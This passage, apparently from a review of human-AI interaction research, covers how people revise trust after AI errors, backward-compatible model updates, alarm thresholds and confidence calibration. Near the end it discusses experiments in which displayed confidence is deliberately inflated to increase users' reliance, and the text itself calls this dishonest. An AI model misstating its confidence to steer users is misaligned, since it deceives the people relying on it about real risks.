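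Reports changed most often when the outcome was far from what the person expected. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found something similar in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where the unknown "data-generating process" was an AI adviser. They had 377 people judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21. When someone already held a firm view, their stated probability hardly moved if the AI agreed and moved much more if it contradicted them. The parallel is loose because these beliefs were about the photograph rather than the AI, but the result fits the idea that a success everyone expected will barely change what people report.

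A designer who tests feedback by having users report their view on a slider should therefore also record their behaviour. If neither their reports nor their reliance on the system changes, users may not have noticed the feedback, and it needs a different form. If their reports change but their reliance doesn't, they have the information and may need help acting on it.

### Errors on easy cases

People take some errors more seriously than others. A driver may excuse a car that loses a lane line in thick fog, because she can hardly see the line either, but if the car drifts across a freshly painted line in plain view, she may wonder what else it can't do.

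*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites experiments by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) as evidence for this reaction. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid that failed only on difficult trials for some of them and on easy trials for others. Errors on easy trials made people trust the aid less and disagree with it more on the difficult trials, where they had most to gain from its help, and they performed worse overall.

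If a human colleague misses an obvious tumour, it is reasonable to infer that they will probably miss a subtle one too. This inference is less reliable for AI systems, because the cases that are hard for them differ from those that are hard for people. An aid that misses an obvious tumour may still be excellent at detecting subtle ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other, similar findings. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks labelled "easy" than when it made them on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss found that people gave lower estimates of accuracy after an error on an easy task.

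Anthis and colleagues expected the same in their preregistered experiment with 577 American adults, but didn't find it. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching chart of seven. They saw one, three or five errors, which fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids differed by about 1 cent depending on whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams, a difference that was not statistically significant.

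This null result makes a large effect of easy errors on bids unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that would matter. The standard error was also about 1 cent, so the data are compatible with easy errors lowering bids by up to about 3 cents more than hard ones, which is as much as two additional errors lowered them. The experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of 5 cents reliably, but the whole drop from one error to five was only 6 cents. Participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them did fall slightly more after easy errors, although this was not one of the preregistered tests.

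The results may also differ from those of Madhavan and colleagues because the pattern of errors was easier to see in the diagram experiment. Its tasks ran from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so the errors came in a block at one end. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate a tool that fails in strange places if they can see where it fails, but they have not tested this yet. If it holds, a designer who cannot remove the X-ray aid's embarrassing errors could still limit the damage by making their pattern obvious.

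### Severe errors and late errors

How people revise their view also depends on the consequences of the error, and possibly on its position in the sequence. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people took the role of a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each participant saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm about a harmless image, and made it first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already rated how serious each possible mistake would be.

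At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Averaged across the conditions, trust was 3.03 with serious mistakes and 3.27 with minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The delta rule predicts that a late error should do more harm than an early one. A participant who starts at 90% with a learning rate of 0.2 ends at 98% if the one error comes first and 13 successes follow. If the error comes last, she ends at 80%, although the AI has the same record of 13 out of 14. Timing alone made much less difference in the ratings, which averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last.

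The evidence that late errors are worse is weaker than it looks. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. The only significant differences between individual conditions were in the military role, between a serious final mistake and either a minor mistake or none. None was between a serious mistake at the end and an equally serious one at the start. When Freel and colleagues left out participants who saw no mistake, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also cite an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe errors did more damage at the beginning than at the end.

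The effect of an error's severity on trust is therefore the safer finding, and it applies mainly where people believe that much is at stake. A user who loses more trust after a serious error has learned how much harm the system's errors can do, which is a good reason to check it more often even if her estimate of its accuracy stays the same. She may be reasoning badly if she also lowers that estimate more than she would after a minor error, since a serious false alarm and a minor one each count as one error.

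Since each participant gave only one rating, the experiment cannot show how long the loss of trust would have lasted. The driving-simulator studies discussed later follow trust for longer after a failure. A late error leaves no time for successes that might restore trust, and in practice many errors come late. A driver whose car swerves just before she parks, or a radiologist who discovers on the last film of her shift that the AI missed a tumour, will have the error in mind until the next morning.

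### How far one error spreads

People also have to decide which other tasks an AI's error is relevant to. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*) asked 203 online workers trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every 12 questions, the workers estimated how many they and another player had each got right. The other player was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers matched the person and the AI to be about equally good at each topic. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

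The workers noticed that the AI was better at some topics than at others. But they assumed that its abilities in different topics were much more closely correlated than a person's would be, and they still assumed this after four rounds of feedback. With the weaker AI, bad results in one topic therefore lowered their estimates for others. After the first round, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where the AI had done better than they expected.

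*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the source of the data on grammar, travel and pictures, found that people's experience with the AI in one task influenced what they expected of it at the start of the next, even though the tasks were unrelated. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate also handed more of the work to it, so these expectations affect decisions.

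This is hard to reconcile with the older finding in Lee and See's review that plant operators lost trust only in the controller that had failed. The operators used separate controllers, whereas these participants thought of the system as a single AI. If that explains the difference, the way a designer divides and labels a product will affect what users learn from its errors. Drivers of a car that presents lane-keeping, distance-keeping and parking as one "pilot" may judge all three by whichever failed last. Separate names might discourage this, but none of these experiments tested that.

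The same habit can also lead to overreliance, for example if a radiologist trusts the aid on bedside films because she trusts it on ordinary ones.

### Whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known claim about reactions to AI errors is that people are unforgiving, a tendency Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) named algorithm aversion. In Anthis and colleagues' summary, people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and punish the tool more harshly than they would a human adviser. Later researchers have also described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, where people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

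Several results support part of Dietvorst's claim. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and found that the aid's failures affected trust and checking more than its correct recommendations did. As the Bayesian benchmark in the previous section shows, anyone who expects a system to succeed should learn more from a failure than from a success, so this asymmetry does not prove that people are unfair to machines.

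Other results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion. Before they saw any scores, the workers in Kelly's experiment expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. After sixteen rounds of scores, they still rated the better AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally good person, and even the weaker AI, which did badly, about 0.2 higher. If seeing errors made people harsher towards machines than towards humans, workers should have ended up rating the AI below the person.

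In the diagram experiment, a participant who expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration, and who didn't mind risk, should have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. The actual bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. People undervalued the tool by 18 cents after one error but by only 4 cents after five, so they reacted to the extra errors less than a third as strongly as the odds would justify. Some may have bid low because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted their ability or disliked the effort. Participants didn't overreact to errors, but they still underrelied on a tool that worked nine times in ten.

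None of these later experiments repeats the situation in which algorithm aversion would do most harm, where people can stop using the AI after it makes an error. Kelly and colleagues asked for estimates and did not let anyone dismiss the AI, and Anthis and colleagues offered no human alternative. In both, people kept seeing results or bidding regardless of their opinion of the tool. Someone who can switch the system off after one bad experience may never see the successes that would change their mind, which is the hot stove effect again. The most plausible reading is that an error moderately lowers people's opinion of an AI, that the effect fades if they keep watching it succeed, and that it becomes permanent mainly when they are free to stop using it. The period just after an early error is therefore important for designers, particularly with an optional feature such as lane-keeping.

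### What to show after an error

The delta rule suggests that when a recent error outweighs the longer record in the user's mind, one remedy is for the system to show the user that record again. Suppose the X-ray aid misses a tumour on a bedside film, and the radiologist's single estimate of its accuracy drops from 90% to 72%. That is far too low for ordinary films and still too high for bedside ones. A message that the aid is "90% accurate overall" would restore her old estimate, and she would again overestimate its accuracy on bedside films by even more.

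A better message would include the new error and give the two records separately, showing that the aid was right on 116 of 201 bedside films and 784 of 800 ordinary ones. The bedside figure has hardly changed, and she can see that the error occurred on a kind of film where errors are common. Madhavan and colleagues similarly advised designers to give operators specific information about what an aid cannot do.

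Users should also learn from the message what else the error bears on. Suppose a car uses a camera for both lane-keeping and its lane-departure alarm, and radar to keep its distance from other cars. If the camera fails to detect a faded lane line, the driver should trust both the steering and the alarm less on similar roads, but the failure is almost no evidence about the radar. She can't work this out herself because she doesn't know which functions share a sensor. The manufacturer, which has this information, could show it on the screen once she has parked, when reading it won't distract her from driving.

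Telling drivers why an error happened only works if the manufacturer knows the cause. If engineers guess that worn paint was responsible when the real fault is a misaligned camera, the message will make drivers too confident on freshly painted roads. Until someone has found the cause, the system should display that it is unknown, and drivers should assume that the fault could recur anywhere.

Users need to see the system's record of past failures during long runs of success as well as after errors. Those who learn by the delta rule become overconfident during such runs. A summary that appears only when trust has dropped would serve to restore trust regardless of the system's accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn about a related trick, in which a designer arranges a system's outputs so that a session ends on a success.

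There is little direct evidence yet that such records work. Biswas and colleagues propose testing cumulative summaries. Participants in the diagram experiment saw a summary of the tool's errors before they bid, but the tool's success rate still affected their bids much less than it should have. A designer who adds a record should therefore check whether users change their decisions in the kinds of cases where the system is weak and keep relying on it where it is strong.

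## Experiments on which errors a system makes and how updates change them

In the ship experiments, the adviser's errors followed no pattern, so students could learn only how often it failed. Most real systems do worse in some conditions than in others, and designers have some control over which conditions those are. They choose between versions of a model, set alarm thresholds, and decide when a new version replaces the old one. Each choice affects what users can learn from the errors, even if the number of errors stays the same.

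### Simple boundaries and blurred ones

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game to test how easily people learn an error boundary. Workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to class each one as defective. They could accept the recommendation or click a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so workers could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

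In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. After an early loss, one worker stopped accepting its advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones and lost money. Her first rule was too narrow, like that of the driver who blames only the bend by the quarry. She learned to override Marvin on the blue ones too, then made one more mistake on a red one before treating all small circles alike. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

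Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors fitted a single description, such as red squares, than when they fitted either of two, such as red squares or small circles. Scores were also generally lower when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible rules to consider.

The researchers then varied how reliably the boundary predicted Marvin's errors. When Marvin failed on 70%, 85% or 100% of the objects inside the boundary and none outside it, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time to 100%, although the 70% and 85% versions were harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it, the share stayed close to 50%.

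That last version also gave workers less reason to learn. Outside the boundary, accepting Marvin's advice earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents in the other versions, so a worker who always clicked "compute" lost little. The researchers hired only 25 workers per version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results describe the more successful learners.

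### When a less accurate system serves better

Under the game's payoffs, a worker can earn more with a system that makes more errors. Suppose one version of Marvin is right on 95 of every 100 objects and its errors follow no pattern. The worker's best strategy is to accept everything, which earns 95 × 4 − 5 × 16, or 300 cents. Another version is right on 90, but all ten errors are on small circles. A worker who knows this computes the small circles, accepts the rest and earns 360 cents.

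A worker who hasn't noticed the pattern earns only 200 cents with the second version. She has to compute at least seven of the ten small circles before that version is better for her. She also needs to be able to do the task herself where the system fails. In the game, the button always gave the right answer for free, but a radiologist who reads bedside films badly gains less from knowing that the aid also reads them badly.

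Some users can also avoid the conditions in which a system fails. A driver who knows that lane-keeping fails on worn paint, for example, can choose a road with fresh paint. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers planted failures in the AI. One failure made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that area. The paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one, a possibility that Lee and See left open.

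A designer can also make the boundary between cases the system handles well and cases it handles badly clearer by withdrawing it from the latter. If the X-ray aid gave no opinion on bedside films, the hospital would lose 116 right answers and 84 wrong ones per 1,000 films, and the aid would be right on 98% of the films it still read. The screen would have to show that the aid had skipped a film, or the radiologist might think it had read the film and found nothing.

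### Updates that fail in new places

In a companion paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues showed that people can perform worse with a more accurate model if it fails where they had learned to trust its predecessor. An update can suddenly make a user's mental model of the system's error boundary wrong, so in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of that work, they look for updates that stay compatible with what users expect.

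The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90% to 95%. The old model made 100 errors and the new one makes 50, but 40 of those 50 are on cases that the old model got right. The new model is therefore right on 860 of the 900 cases that the old model got right, which is a compatibility of 95.6%.

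That figure is close to the lowest possible, although it sounds reassuring. Compatibility would be 94.4% even if all 50 errors fell on cases that the old model got right, and about 95% if they fell at random. A developer should therefore also report the number of new errors and the conditions in which they occur.

A user who had learned exactly where the old model failed would have checked those 100 cases, accepted the other 900, and let no errors through. If she kept the same habits after the update, she would check 90 cases that no longer need checking and let 40 errors through. A user who accepts everything would benefit, because uncaught errors would fall from 100 to 50. With these numbers, the update harms anyone who had been catching more than about 56 of the old model's 100 errors, at least until they learn where the new model fails.

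### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce a penalty for its errors. To make an update more compatible, Bansal and colleagues proposed a second penalty that applies only to cases the old model got right:

total penalty = penalty for all errors + λ × penalty for new errors

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a larger weight λ will probably raise compatibility and lower accuracy, because it pushes the new model towards the old one's predictions. The second penalty does not discourage the model from correcting old errors.

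Suppose that, with this penalty, training could also produce a model that makes 60 errors, of which only ten are new. Its accuracy is 94% and its compatibility 98.9%. If each error counts as 1, its total penalty is 60 + 10λ, compared with 50 + 40λ for the more accurate model, so training will favour it once λ exceeds one third. The table shows how many errors would get past three kinds of user who keep their old habits:

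| User | Old model (90% accurate) | Most accurate update (95%) | More compatible update (94%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Checks half of the cases where the old model failed | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Checks every case where the old model failed | 0 | 40 | 10 |

The more compatible update is better for users who know the old model, but new users, who have nothing to relearn, do better with the more accurate one. Experienced users may eventually learn the new boundary, but the lost percentage point of accuracy causes ten more errors in every 1,000 cases for as long as the model is in use. A penalty therefore makes most sense where users are experienced, errors are serious and relearning is slow.

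### Whether users notice an update

Users can relearn a boundary only if they realise it has moved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. In their own experiment, participants helped train a software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, they corrected its moves and received an updated agent, after a warning that updates can do harm.

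One group got only a text notice and had to accept the update. The other groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. Each of these groups watched the agents on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the agents' scores differed most. Showing the board with the biggest difference significantly improved people's judgement of whether an update had helped, especially when the update had made the agent worse.

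A hospital could do something similar by running both versions of the X-ray aid on archived films and showing radiologists the films on which the versions disagree. One striking film could mislead them, since the new version may fail badly on it and still do better on most others. The hospital should also show how many errors the update fixed and how many it introduced for each type of film.

*The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes how over-the-air updates can wirelessly change either a car's core software or applications such as navigation and entertainment. If the driver sees the same "update installed" message after both kinds of update, she can't tell whether lane-keeping works differently. Suppose the new software handles worn paint but sometimes follows strips of repair tar. She will keep watching closely on an old country road with worn paint but relax on a newly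 repaired motorway, where the tar may mislead the system. The update message should tell her about both the improvement and the problem with tar.

Researchers are beginning to treat this as a problem to study. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends long-term evaluations that include changes in a car's abilities and measure whether drivers recognise its new limits. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) warns that software updates and drivers' adaptation may together produce unforeseen behaviour. Neither the recommendation nor the warning is a finding about drivers, so it remains uncertain how far the results from games apply to the road.

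### Misses, false alarms and the alarm threshold

The designer of an alarm trades false alarms against misses when setting its threshold. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which here has the narrower meaning of carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

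*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) reports an experiment comparing the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. Each student followed a drifting target with a joystick while judging whether a gauge reading had left its safe range. Half of the 80 main trials contained a real failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials, one with 32 false alarms and no misses, the other with 32 misses and no false alarms. Students in these two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

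Misses did not make students slower to act on an alarm. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its correct alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms weakened both students' response to alarms and their reliance on silence. Students with the alarm prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still went along with 35% of the false alarms. They also followed the target less accurately than the perfect-alarm group while their alarm was silent, because they were watching the gauge even though the silence was always correct.

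Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, but their experiment made misses unusually easy to handle. Students expected misses and encountered one in 40% of trials, so they watched the gauge and caught 95% of them. A driver whose system misses one hazard in 500 has little reason to watch so closely. The groups were also small, with eight students each and one later excluded.

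False alarms may have done more damage partly because they are easier to notice. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made misses and false alarms equally noticeable in a drone task with 68 participants, and trust fell by similar amounts. Participants still complied with alarms more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. Because people can report similar trust in two aids but respond to them differently, a designer needs to measure responses to alarms and to silence separately.

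For the X-ray aid, suppose 20 of 1,000 films show a tumour. At a low threshold, the software boxes 19 of the tumours and 200 harmless shadows. At a high threshold, it boxes 15 tumours and 30 shadows. The low threshold marks four more tumours, but only 9% of its boxes contain one, compared with a third at the high threshold. Suppose also that the radiologist follows up every box at the high threshold and finds no unmarked tumours at either setting. She will then find fewer tumours at the low threshold if false alarms lead her to dismiss more than about one in five of the real tumours it marks.

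A designer should therefore choose the threshold by how many real problems users catch with the system and how quickly they catch them, rather than by how many the software detects. The extra 1.3 seconds that Dixon's students took would hardly matter to a radiologist, but a car at 90 km/h travels 32 metres in that time. The delay may be shorter for drivers, since looking at the road is easier than working out a gauge reading. The simulator studies discussed later test both kinds of error with drivers.

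### Large errors, small errors and unrelated tasks

Errors also differ in size. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people played a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need. They got a useful rule of thumb for one crop and had to work out their own for the other. After watching the AI's predictions and practising, they chose between its prediction and their own for each crop in each of ten paid rounds.

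For two groups, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, and its only errors came from random variation in the water needed. It was usually off by up to 5 units in one group, while in the other it was exactly right four times in five and otherwise off by up to 27 units. For the harder crop, participants delegated 78% of predictions to the AI when its errors were small and frequent, and 71% when they were occasional and sometimes large. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes to risk and skill with numbers.

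The lower figure seems to reflect participants' self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI. Participants who faced occasional large errors were more confident in their own predictions for the harder crop, even though those predictions were less accurate than the other group's. Cases without random variation may have made them feel they had worked out the rule.

Systematic errors on one crop also changed how much people delegated for the other. When the AI did badly on the harder crop, delegation for the easier one fell from 46% to 35% with small random errors and from 52% to 41% with occasional large ones, although the AI's predictions for the easier crop were as good as before. When the AI did badly on the easier crop, people delegated more of the predictions for the harder one (82%, compared with 71%) if the random errors were occasional and large.

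A developer might reasonably give up some accuracy on cases that users handle well to improve the system on cases where they need help. These results suggest testing whether that trade-off changes how much users rely on the system in both kinds of cases. The effect may be weaker for functions as different as lane-keeping and parking, since both of the experiment's tasks were about watering crops.

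### Boundaries too complicated to learn

The main objection to designing for learnable errors is that modern neural networks may not make any. In Marvin's game and the battle game, researchers set the error boundaries using features that people could see. A real network may fail on one X-ray and succeed on another that looks the same to the radiologist, because it responds to details she can't see. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, and the resulting errors look random to the user. Anthis and colleagues point to general-purpose AI systems that summarise vast amounts of text but miscount the letters in common words. Evidence on real systems is also limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

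The objection is strongest for systems that people use for almost anything. Lane-keeping and X-ray aids do narrower jobs, and even a blurred boundary can be useful for them. Most of the X-ray aid's errors are on bedside films, but it is right on most of those films, so a radiologist may never discover the pattern herself. Developers can find such patterns in testing and tell users about them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on subgroups of cases. The training experiments discussed later test ways of teaching people a boundary before they use the system.

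Users don't need a system to fail as a person would. Anthis and colleagues observe that people rely on calculators without hesitation because calculators behave as they expect, even though a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't handle language.

Before release, a developer can check whether a system has a boundary worth teaching. A program can search the test results for a short rule, based only on conditions users can see, that captures as many errors as possible in as few cases as possible. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work that mapped errors this way for debugging, using decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. If the best rule covers 20% of cases and 84% of errors, as the bedside rule does, users should learn it. A rule that covers 20% of cases but only 25% of errors will hardly help them, and they will need warnings on individual cases instead.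 The developer should confirm the rule on new cases, because a search through thousands of rules will find some that fit by luck. The developer should also repeat the search after every update.

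## Experiments on showing confidence and reasons in decision support

When no simple rule separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones, a designer can mark the doubtful cases one by one. The software can display how confident it is, give a reason for its answer, or require users to decide before they see the answer. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with members of the public who judged photographs, meals or census records. Nearly all of these experiments measure decisions made while the display is on the screen, and few test what people have learned once it is gone.

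### What a confidence score should mean

Confidence calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy at that confidence. If the X-ray aid displays 70% on 100 films, it should be right on about 70 of them. Developers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group cases by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

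A small average gap between displayed confidence and accuracy can hide a large gap on some cases. Suppose the aid displays 99% confidence on the 800 ordinary films, where it is right 98% of the time, and 80% on the 200 bedside films, where it is right 58% of the time. The weighted average gap is only 5.2 percentage points, which looks respectable. But the gap is 1 point on the ordinary films and 22 points on the bedside films, where the radiologist most needs a warning.

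A well-calibrated score can also be useless. If the aid displayed 90% on every film, the score would match its overall accuracy but wouldn't help the radiologist decide which films to reread. Separate scores for ordinary and bedside films could be just as well calibrated, and would show her which kind the aid gets wrong more often.

### Better-placed trust, same decisions

Even a good confidence score may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether a person in a 1994 US census file earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice rounds, participants made 40 predictions. Each time, they answered first and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the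 model was right about similar people.

Participants who saw the model's confidence score switched to the model's answer more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see the score switched about equally often at every level of confidence. Showing the score therefore helped people calibrate their trust case by case, but it did not improve final accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that the model and the participants found the same cases hard. The model was right 75% of the time and participants working alone 65%. Participants knew when to doubt the model, but their own answers were no more accurate than the model's, even where it was least confident.

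Suppose an X-ray aid is right on 60% of the films where it is least confident, the radiologist alone is right on 55% of them, and their errors are unrelated. If each film needs a yes or no, they will disagree on 49 films in 100, and the aid will be right on 27 of those. She would therefore do worse by overruling it than by accepting its answer, even though its confidence is low. If she is instead right on 80% of these films, they will disagree on 44 in 100, and she will be right on 32 of those.

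Before adding a confidence score, a designer should find out how well users do alone on the low-confidence cases. If they do no better than the system, low-scoring cases should go to a second reader or another test.

In another condition, participants knew the model lacked information about marital status, the most important of the eight facts. This did not significantly change how often they switched. But each combination of conditions had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

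### Scores that mislead

People follow a confidence signal even when it is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

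The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence label fitted the answer on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was misleading on seven, and was medium on five. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. People gave up right answers for wrong advice more readily when the AI's confidence was high, and they rejected right advice most when its confidence was low. They rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale).

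The 20-point gain is better read as an upper limit on what real systems would achieve. Labels that fit every time would require a system that could detect all its own errors, whereas even a properly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain. The fitting and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

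Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a milder and more realistic mismatch. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone get about 65% of these photographs right. The AI got 70% right, and its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants judged ten practice photographs and 30 more, and were never told the right answers.

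A second experiment, with 126 people, added "trust calibration support". Before the practice photographs, participants read that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then got feedback on each practice photograph and, at the end, on the AI's overall accuracy.

| Average confidence shown (AI right on 70%) | Support | Recognised the mismatch | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy from advice |
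|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

When the system's stated confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people without support lost roughly five of the 12 points they could have gained from its advice. They accepted more wrong answers when the system was overconfident and rejected more right ones when it was underconfident. Most thought its confidence was about right.

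### Warning people about the score

With support, about three-quarters of participants recognised that the AI's confidence score was inaccurate, but their decisions hardly improved. In the overconfident group, overreliance fell by about ten points and underreliance rose by seven. Participants lowered their trust in the AI's predictions as well as in its confidence, although the predictions were as accurate as before. People with the underconfident AI didn't accept its advice more often, even though they had been told that it was better than its score suggested.

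The wording of the message about overconfidence may partly explain this result. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual one. The support was also tested in a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive it. The comparison between people with and without support is therefore less reliable than the comparison between confidence levels.

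These results seem to conflict with the dot experiments described earlier, in which people learned to correct for a biased score. But those participants had 50 rounds of feedback and saw about 25 errors, while the city participants had ten rounds and saw about three. A short warning gave the city participants a reason for doubt, but they didn't have enough practice to learn how to use it.

Li and colleagues conclude that the real remedy is to calibrate the score. A developer with test data can often do this by rescaling it. If the aid is right on 70% of the films it marks 80%, it should display 70% for those films. Where that isn't possible, a message such as "at 80%, this aid has been right on 70 films in 100" would at least give the corrected figure, which a label like "overconfident" does not. None of these experiments tested that wording.

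Telling people how reliable a system is does not always make them more cautious. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues of an aid for telling friend from foe in combat. People who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who didn't. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) explored other designs for adjusting users' expectations. Fregosi and colleagues cite it for evidence that stated confidence and other cues affect whether people accept a suggestion. An honest statement of reliability presumably raises or lowers reliance depending on what users assumed beforehand, so a designer should ask users what they assume before showing it to them.

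### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people misread calibrated scores, a designer could change the scores until people respond to them well. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. In their first round of data, people who saw advice changed their answer only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would change their answer and by how much, then used it to search for the way of distorting the displayed confidence that would produce the best final answers.

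The distortion works on the log-odds of the confidence in the recommended answer:

displayed log-odds = α × true log-odds + β

If α and β are both 1, a true confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The displayed confidence is never below 73%. The recommendation stays the same.

The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and showed them either the original or the distorted confidence. Accuracy rose more with the distorted version in nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up with British participants, accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

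The size of the AI's advantage helps reconcile this result with the harm that Li's team found from overconfidence. The advice was right on about 90% of questions in the paintings task and 87% in the cities task, while people alone were right on 64% and 71%. Someone who underuses a much more accurate adviser will gain from almost anything that makes them rely on it more. In the city experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI was only about five percentage points more accurate than people, so extra reliance added nearly as many errors as it removed.

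Another objection is that the technique is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and state that the methods are not ready for practical use. A radiologist who is shown 80% when the developer knows the figure is 60% may give a patient the wrong odds, or skip a test that the true figure would have justified. Li and colleagues add that someone with a stake in the decision could use the same technique against the user.

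The benefit may not last either. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, and the method assumes that people do not adapt. A radiologist who learned the outcomes would eventually notice that readings marked "80%" were right six times in ten. She would probably discount the score, and she might distrust the aid's readings too. Until then she would learn less from its errors, because all its doubtful readings would look fairly reliable. A designer who finds that users reject good advice could show the true score next to the users' own record, for example that readers who overruled the aid on such films were usually wrong.

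### Doubt in words

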